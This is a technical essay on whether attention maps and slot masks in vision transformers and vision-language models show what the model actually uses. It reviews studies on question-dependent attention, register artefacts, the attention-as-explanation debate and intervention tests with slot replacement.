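A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. An image encoder turns the image into patch vectors, and a connector converts these into "image tokens" that a language model can process. The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question, then produces the answer one token at a time. The encoder receives no text. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied model, the connector doesn't receive the question either. InstructBLIP is an exception in that its connector also receives the question.

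The order of the tokens also limits what the question can change. In most of these language models, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Since the image tokens come before the question, the question can't change their vectors in any layer of the language model. It can only change how much the question and answer tokens draw on them. If the user put the question before the image, the image tokens could draw on it too. Language models whose input tokens can also draw on later ones, such as the one in a common version of BLIP-2, don't have this restriction.

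The attention from later tokens to the patches does change with the question. Measuring the change takes some care, because certain patches attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the attention map for a question *q* by the map for a neutral instruction *q*′, "Write a general description of the image":

$$A_{\mathrm{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

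Suppose the patch showing a bottle's label has an attention weight of 0.02 for a question about the label and 0.01 for the neutral instruction, while an empty corner has 0.10 for both. For the question, the corner gets five times as much attention as the label, but the relative attention is 2 for the label and 1 for the corner.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 4,370 questions about text in photographs. They compared the relative attention inside the box around the answer with the average for all boxes of the same size. The ratio was well above 1 in most layers of every model, and it was similar whether the model answered correctly or not. This is good evidence that attention depends on the question, but it doesn't settle whether attention explains the model's answer.

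Dividing by a neutral map can give a patch a high ratio for a negligible amount of attention if the patch's weight in that map is tiny. A general description also isn't entirely neutral, because it would probably mention the woman and the mugs. The method may therefore underestimate the effect of a question about the most prominent object.

Other researchers have adopted the same comparison. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) uses it for satellite and aerial images, where generically prominent regions often dominate the raw maps, and *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) applies it to eight medical models. *Constructive Distortion* (2025) compares maps with and without the division in every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and finds that maps from about layer 15 onwards consistently cover the region relevant to the question.

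Attention also changes when the object stays the same and only the form of the question differs. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 10,000 questions as open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions that need the same visual information. In the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 19% of the attention fell on the relevant object for open-ended questions, compared with about 12% for yes/no and 13% for multiple choice. The attention maps were alike for all three forms in the early layers and diverged from about layer 12. Rewording the question itself had about three times as much effect as changing an added line such as "Answer with Yes or No".

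So a different map doesn't necessarily mean that the model is focusing on a different object. Comparing "Is the mug blue?" with "What is on the plate?" changes both the object and the form of the question. A fairer comparison would ask the same question about the mug and the plate, with several rewordings of each to show how much the map varies for one object.

The result also depends on which token the attention map is taken from. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) found that, in the middle layers of three models, the answer tokens put 14% to 17% of their attention on the relevant region, about 1.5 times as much as the position just before the answer. By then, the model has already produced part of the answer, so these maps reflect the answer as well as the question.

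A model's attention map for a question can also depend on earlier questions about the same image. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested 14 models with one question at a time and found 1.75 to 4.01 times as much attention on the relevant region as on random boxes of the same size. It had no neutral instruction for comparison, so some of this difference may reflect how prominent the objects were. When the models received several questions about one scene together, the earlier questions shifted attention for later ones towards the earlier targets. The study traces this shift to two steps, in which information passes from the image to the earlier questions and then from those questions to the current one.

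Attention can't recover details that the encoder has lost. LLaVA-1.5 was right 39% of the time when the region showing the answer covered less than 0.5% of the image. Adding an enlarged crop around that region raised this to 70%, although the model had often attended to the right region without the crop. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the model's attention to choose a crop and run the encoder again on the enlarged region. The question then affects which pixels the encoder receives, even though no text enters it.

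### Which components can change

| Model | Same for every instruction | Can change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | Image encoder's features | Decoder's copy of the features, masks and their ranking |
| SAM 3 | Image encoder's features | Features after fusion, object proposals and masks |
| HQES followed by a choice of mask | All masks | The mask that the later component uses |
| SteerViT | Frozen weights, patch vectors before the first text layer | Later patch vectors and attention maps |
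| LLaVA-1.5 | Image encoder's features, image tokens in every layer | Question and answer tokens, and their attention to patches |
| LLaVA-1.5 with automatic cropping | Features of the full image | The crop and its features |

An engineer can check any entry in the middle column by running the model with two instructions and comparing the component's outputs, which should match except for rounding. A difference in the last column is harder to interpret. SAM's masks for "shirt" and "woman" may come from regions that its features already distinguish, and LLaVA-1.5 may shift its attention from a mug to a plate without grouping the patches of either object.

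## Whether an attention map shows what the model sees

Suppose an attention map is bright over a mug and dark elsewhere. Here, "seeing the mug" means that the model keeps information from the mug's region together and that this information affects its output. The map supports the conclusion that the model sees the mug only if the map really outlines the mug, the outline stays much the same after small changes in how someone produces the map, and the model uses the outlined region as a unit. The third condition is the hardest to establish from a picture.

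### Outlines in DINO and its successors

DINO popularized looking for objects in attention maps. Like most vision transformers, it has a class token, a vector that belongs to no single patch but draws on the patches in every layer and ends up as a summary of the image. A last layer with six attention heads gives six maps of where the class token got its information. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that these heads cover different objects or parts, including small and partly hidden ones, although the model learned without labels or masks.

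"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" evaluates attention maps by turning each one into a mask, made of the fewest patches that together hold at least 60% of the attention. If five patches have weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the mask consists of the first two. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the intersection over union with the annotated objects was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline. DINO's maps follow objects, but they make rough masks. The scores are for the best attention head, which a user without annotations would have to guess.

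DINOv2 has better features for many purposes, but its attention maps have bright spots in empty parts of the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to about 2% of the patch vectors, which are roughly ten times as long as the others. These vectors appear only in the larger DINOv2 models, and only after about a third of training.

To find out what the long vectors contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors. The classifiers recognised the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a long vector, against 17.1% from an ordinary one. But they were worse at locating the patch from a long vector (22.8% correct, against 41.7%). The network seems to reuse patches of plain sky or wall to store information about the whole image, so high attention on a patch of sky doesn't necessarily mean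 that the model found something interesting there.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained the network with a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch and can serve as storage in place of the patch vectors. The long patch vectors disappeared and the maps became smooth. LOST, a method that finds objects from a transformer's features without labels, then located an object correctly in 55.4% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. This was still below the 61.9% it had reached with the original DINO. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, registers cleaned up the maps but slightly lowered the LOST score, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

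Registers can be added without retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in OpenCLIP cause the long vectors to form. By editing the activity of such neurons, they could move the bright spots to any patches, even arranging them in the shape of a heart. They could also move the spots out of the image into one added blank vector, which left OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 71.3%. The brightest places on the original map were therefore poor evidence of which parts of the photograph the classification depended on.

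A map without spots can still favour the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) identifies the patch whose vector is most similar to the class token, which is a different measure from attention weight. In photographs with one annotated object, that patch lay inside the object's box 42.7% of the time for a transformer trained with labels, 41.5% when the transformer had registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network.

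### Different maps of one image

Even a good outline may be only one of many that the same model produces. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares attention maps layer by layer across transformers trained in different ways. In the late layers, maps from models trained with labels or captions fit objects much worse than maps from models trained on images alone, but the gap is smaller in the early and middle layers. The fit also depends on which token is the query. In CLIP's last layer, the average of the patches' attention maps fits objects much better than the class token's map. A researcher could therefore conclude that CLIP's last layer misses the object or outlines it fairly well, depending on which map they drew.

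The picture of how a model divides a scene can change with the head, the layer and the query. It can also change with the random start, as with IODINE's Tetris blocks, the number of slots, as in DINOSAUR, or the instruction, as with CTRL-O's skier.

Each attention map still accurately shows how one head in one layer, or one slot in one run, weighted the patches. That alone doesn't support a claim about the whole model, such as "the model sees the mug." For slots, the comparison between repeated random starts described earlier shows how much variation to expect between runs.

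Choosing the map after looking at the results is a more serious problem. A transformer with 12 layers of six heads produces 72 class-token maps per image. If each map independently had a 5% chance of fitting the mug well by accident, at least one would fit 97.5% of the time. Heads aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but an engineer should still choose the head using other photographs before looking at this one.

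### Why a large weight may have little effect

Some of Darcet and colleagues' registers have attention maps that cover separate objects, much as slots do. But the network discards all registers after its last layer, so a register's map in that layer could outline a mug perfectly without affecting the output.

Language researchers disagreed about this in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text, attend to some of its words and then classify it. In one example, a network put most of its attention on the word "waste" in a hostile film review and classified the review as negative. They found other attention weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that led to almost the same prediction. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so it is misleading to explain the prediction by pointing to the word with the most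 attention.

They also compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. The agreement on film reviews averaged only 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that a trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights a network used can be one explanation of its answer, even if other weights would lead to the same answer. On some datasets the test couldn't show much, because attention hardly affected performance. On a set of news articles, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964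 to 0.960.

Their most useful experiment gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with weights from the original network, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend to different words while making similar predictions. The original network's weights evidently identify informative words. On hospital records of patients with anaemia, though, the weights from the network trained to attend to different words did as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931).

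I think both sides were partly right, since learned attention can carry information about which inputs matter without identifying what produced a particular answer.

The same problem arises in a vision transformer. In the last layer, the class token's new value *o* is roughly

$$o = \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_n v_n \;+ \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{other vectors}} a_r v_r \;+\; o^{\text{previous}}$$

where *a* stands for attention weights and *v* for values. The other vectors are the registers and the class token itself, and the last term is the class token's value from the layer before, which a skip connection adds to the result. An attention map over the image shows only the weights *a*ₙ.

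A large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, a 2020 paper on language models, therefore recommends measuring the length of the weighted value rather than just the weight, which it calls norm-based analysis. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a value of length 1. Something similar may happen in OpenCLIP, where Darcet and colleagues saw the background spots clearly in the keys and queries but not in the values. Those patches could therefore attract a lot of attention but pass on little of what made them stand out.

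A patch's value may also contain information from other patches, because earlier layers have already mixed them. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. When they used a simpler encoder that didn't mix the words before attention, the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests the effect of mixing in vision transformers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks patch vectors down into many separate features, and examines which parts of the image make a feature active. The test starts with a blank image and adds the original patches back one by one. The feature recovered much faster when the patches with the largest estimated effect on it were added first than when the order began with the patches where it was most active. Where a feature is active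 is therefore an unreliable guide to which parts of the image caused the activity.

In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues hid the half of the patches whose vectors most resembled the class token, and accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead hid the patches that resembled it least. They attribute this to information about the object spreading into the background during processing, which makes background patches resemble the class token even though their pixels contribute almost nothing.

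Finally, information can bypass the patches in the last layer. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, let the class token of DINOv2 models with registers attend either to patches only or to registers only. In the small and base models, the output from patches alone was almost the same as the full output, so the attention map showed fairly accurately where the last layer got its information. In the large and giant models, the two outputs differed more, and a classifier trained on the full output did poorly on the output from patches alone.

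For one photograph, the map from the giant model with registers looked clean, but the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the layer's full attention output was −0.009, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Lappe and Giese say the gap is not this large for every image. The giant model without registers has a related problem, because most of its final summary comes through the skip connection. So registers made the maps of large models tidier, but the maps still don't reliably show what goes into the summary.

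### Testing maps by hiding patches

These mechanisms show how a map can mislead, but how often it does is an empirical matter. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removes an image's 196 patches one by one, first from the most important to the least according to a map, and then in the opposite order. It measures the area under the classifier's performance curve each time and takes the difference:

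$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

If the map is right, removing the brightest patches does damage immediately and removing the darkest does little, so the difference is large. A random order should score about 0. Attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, scored 0.27 on ImageNet, and the best of the other three methods scored 0.38. The gap was much wider on PASCAL VOC images, at 0.15 against 0.46. Attention maps therefore contain some information about which patches matter, but other methods recover more.

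The results for medical vision-language models are worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests whether heatmaps for chest X-rays overlap with the annotated abnormality more than with shifted or random boxes, whether they match radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the patches they highlight affects the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these tests. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them, which suggests that the tests aren't too strict to pass.

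### Right answers from the wrong slot

Slots seem to avoid this problem, because a model can pass all its visual information through a few of them. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) tested whether such a model answers questions using the slot that covers the relevant object.

They built vision-language models in which seven slots replace the usual grid of image tokens. They kept the slot model frozen and trained a connector and a language model to use its output. For the test, they took 10,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs that records which objects each answer depends on. They used SAM 2 to turn the objects' boxes into masks, and left out images that had more than seven boxes or whose boxes covered less than a tenth of the area.

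Their measure, attribution-aware grounded accuracy or AwGA, gives no credit for a wrong answer. For a right one, it ranks the slots by the gradient of the answer with respect to each slot, keeps the top *K*, and compares their combined mask *A* with the mask *G* of the relevant objects:

$$\mathrm{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\cdot \mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Top}_K(A_i),\, G_i\big)$$

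*N* is the number of questions, and *K* is the number of objects that the question depends on. An older measure, grounded accuracy, uses the predicted masks without checking which slots the answer depended on. These are the results in percent with the smaller of two language models, Phi-2:

| Slot model | Mask overlap | Right answers | Grounded accuracy | AwGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features | 48.0 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 11.9 |
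| DINOSAUR with a retrained encoder | 59.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| SPOT, which also rebuilds features | 53.8 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
| StableLSD, which rebuilds the image | 47.9 | 64.6 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| mFRESA, which rebuilds both | 56.9 | 67.6 | 39.2 | 13.9 |

Dividing the last two columns by the share of right answers gives the average overlap when the model is right. For mFRESA, Singh and colleagues' own model, it is 0.58 for the predicted masks but only 0.21 for the masks of the slots with the largest gradients. If a question concerns one object and only one of the seven slots covers it, picking a slot at random would give an average overlap of about 0.08. The models do better than that, but the slots that most affect the answer are often not the ones a person would point to. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, SPOT and StableLSD give the right answer while relying mainly on the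 wrong slot.

AwGA doesn't count how often this happens. If two slots share one object, *K* is 1 and the score drops even when the model uses the correct slots. The gradient also measures sensitivity to small changes in a slot, not the effect of removing it. With another gradient-based method, mFRESA's score was 9.5 instead of 13.9, although the ranking of the models stayed similar. The low scores are a good reason to doubt that masks explain answers, but removing slots would test this more directly.

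The model can answer correctly despite a wrong slot for at least two reasons. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the slot for the table may contain the colour of the mug. The language model can also guess. On the full GQA test, a version that received random noise instead of an image answered 38.2% of questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for mFRESA and 57.8% for a model with all 196 DINOv2 patch vectors.

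Slots also hold a lot of usable information, since in those figures seven vectors recover most of the gain from 196. Slots do less well on harder tests. When the larger language model had to choose between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one, it was right 83.2% of the time with mFRESA's slots and 88.1% with DINOv2's patches.

An earlier comparison was more favourable to slots. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 852 question-answering networks on 15 kinds of image representation, using three synthetic datasets and one of photographs. Large pretrained models did about as well as the best slot-based ones but usually needed more computation and a larger question-answering network. Forming slots from a pretrained model's features gave comparable or better accuracy with less computation.

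However, the model with the best masks doesn't always have the most useful slots. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the DINOSAUR version with a retrained encoder had the best masks on COCO. But on VQAv2, a standard set of questions, it answered fewer correctly than the version with frozen DINOv2 features (61.0% against 63.8%). They suspect that retraining on a fairly small dataset made the features less general.

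### When a map is good evidence

Attention maps still have a reasonable defence, because attention weights are part of the computation and the map correctly records how one step weighted its inputs. How well the map explains the output depends on what those inputs contain and whether anything else contributes to the output. The map corresponds fairly well to what the model uses in Jain and Wallace's simple encoder and in the smaller DINOv2 models. *There is More to Attention* (2025) also defends attention in vision transformers. It proposes filtering the maps statistically before combining them across layers, and reports that this makes them more faithful to the model and easier for people to accept as explanations.

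Slots have a further advantage when a readout receives nothing else from the image, because the dark areas of their attention maps can then be as informative as the bright ones. Anything the readout learns about the mug must have come through a slot, and each slot collects its information through attention. If the encoder has hardly mixed the patches, a region that stays dark in a slot's maps can have contributed almost nothing to that slot.

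All the rounds need to be checked, though, because a slot can retain information from an early round, when it still covered parts of several objects, and the last round's map doesn't show this. With an encoder such as DINOv2, which mixes patches heavily, even the maps from all rounds show only which positions a slot drew on. The information at those positions may come from anywhere in the image.

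Locatello and colleagues cautioned against relying on the maps to explain predictions, especially when people can't interpret the input features. Their warning therefore applies even more to later models, whose slots group the features of large pretrained transformers.

### From a picture to a claim

To establish that a model uses a region, an engineer has to change something and observe the output. With slots, this means replacing one slot and leaving the others alone. If *p* is the probability of the model's original answer, the effect of slot *j* is

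$$E_j = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all slots}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{slot } j \text{ replaced})$$

The effect of removing part of a model depends on what replaces it. Jiang and colleagues found that switching off the neurons behind OpenCLIP's bright spots lowered its accuracy by about 20%, while moving the spots to an added vector did no harm. The network's accuracy therefore depended on the stored information, but not on its position. Setting a slot to zero could similarly do harm just because the model has never received an empty slot, so a slot from another photograph is usually a better replacement.

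Removal can also miss real effects. If two slots both contain the mug's colour, replacing just one doesn't change the answer, and the engineer would have to replace both to see that the model uses them. Swapping in specific content is often more informative, because the engineer can predict which new answer the model should give. Li and colleagues ran a similar kind of test on DINOv2, a model without slots, by shuffling the object component inside it.

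Suppose an engineer gives a question-answering model with seven slots the photograph of the woman at the table and asks for the colour of the mug on the left, which is blue. The model answers "blue", and the map of slot 3 covers the mug. From this, the engineer can conclude only that slot 3 had a larger share of the mug's patches than any other slot in the last round.

She first runs the model with 20 random starts and finds a slot with roughly the same outline in 18 of them. She also rewords the question and asks about the plate. This model forms its slots before it receives the question, so for a given start the question doesn't change the map, but it could change which slots affect the answer.

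In each of the 18 runs, she then replaces the mug's slot with one from a photograph without mugs. The probability of "blue" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 on average. Replacing any other slot lowers it by at most 0.05. When she swaps in the slot of a red mug, the model usually answers "red". It also gives the new mug's shape when asked about shape. The mug's properties change together while the answers about the plate stay the same, which is evidence that the slot works as a unit.

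The slot might still get the colour from somewhere other than the mug. To test this, the engineer makes two edited copies of the photograph, one with the mug painted green and one with an equal area of the table painted green. If only the first edit changes the answer to "green", she can claim that, for most random starts and the wordings she tried, the model's answers about this mug depend on a slot that gets the mug's colour from the mug itself.

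The swaps could have given different results with the same attention map. If replacing slot 3 had no effect but replacing the table's slot changed "blue" to another colour, the map would still correctly show where slot 3 drew its information, but the answer would have depended on the table's slot. The successful result also covers only one photograph and questions about a mug's properties. To claim that the model generally treats mugs as units, she would need to repeat the swaps on many photographs, including some with a mug on a tray, where the model might reasonably use one slot for both.
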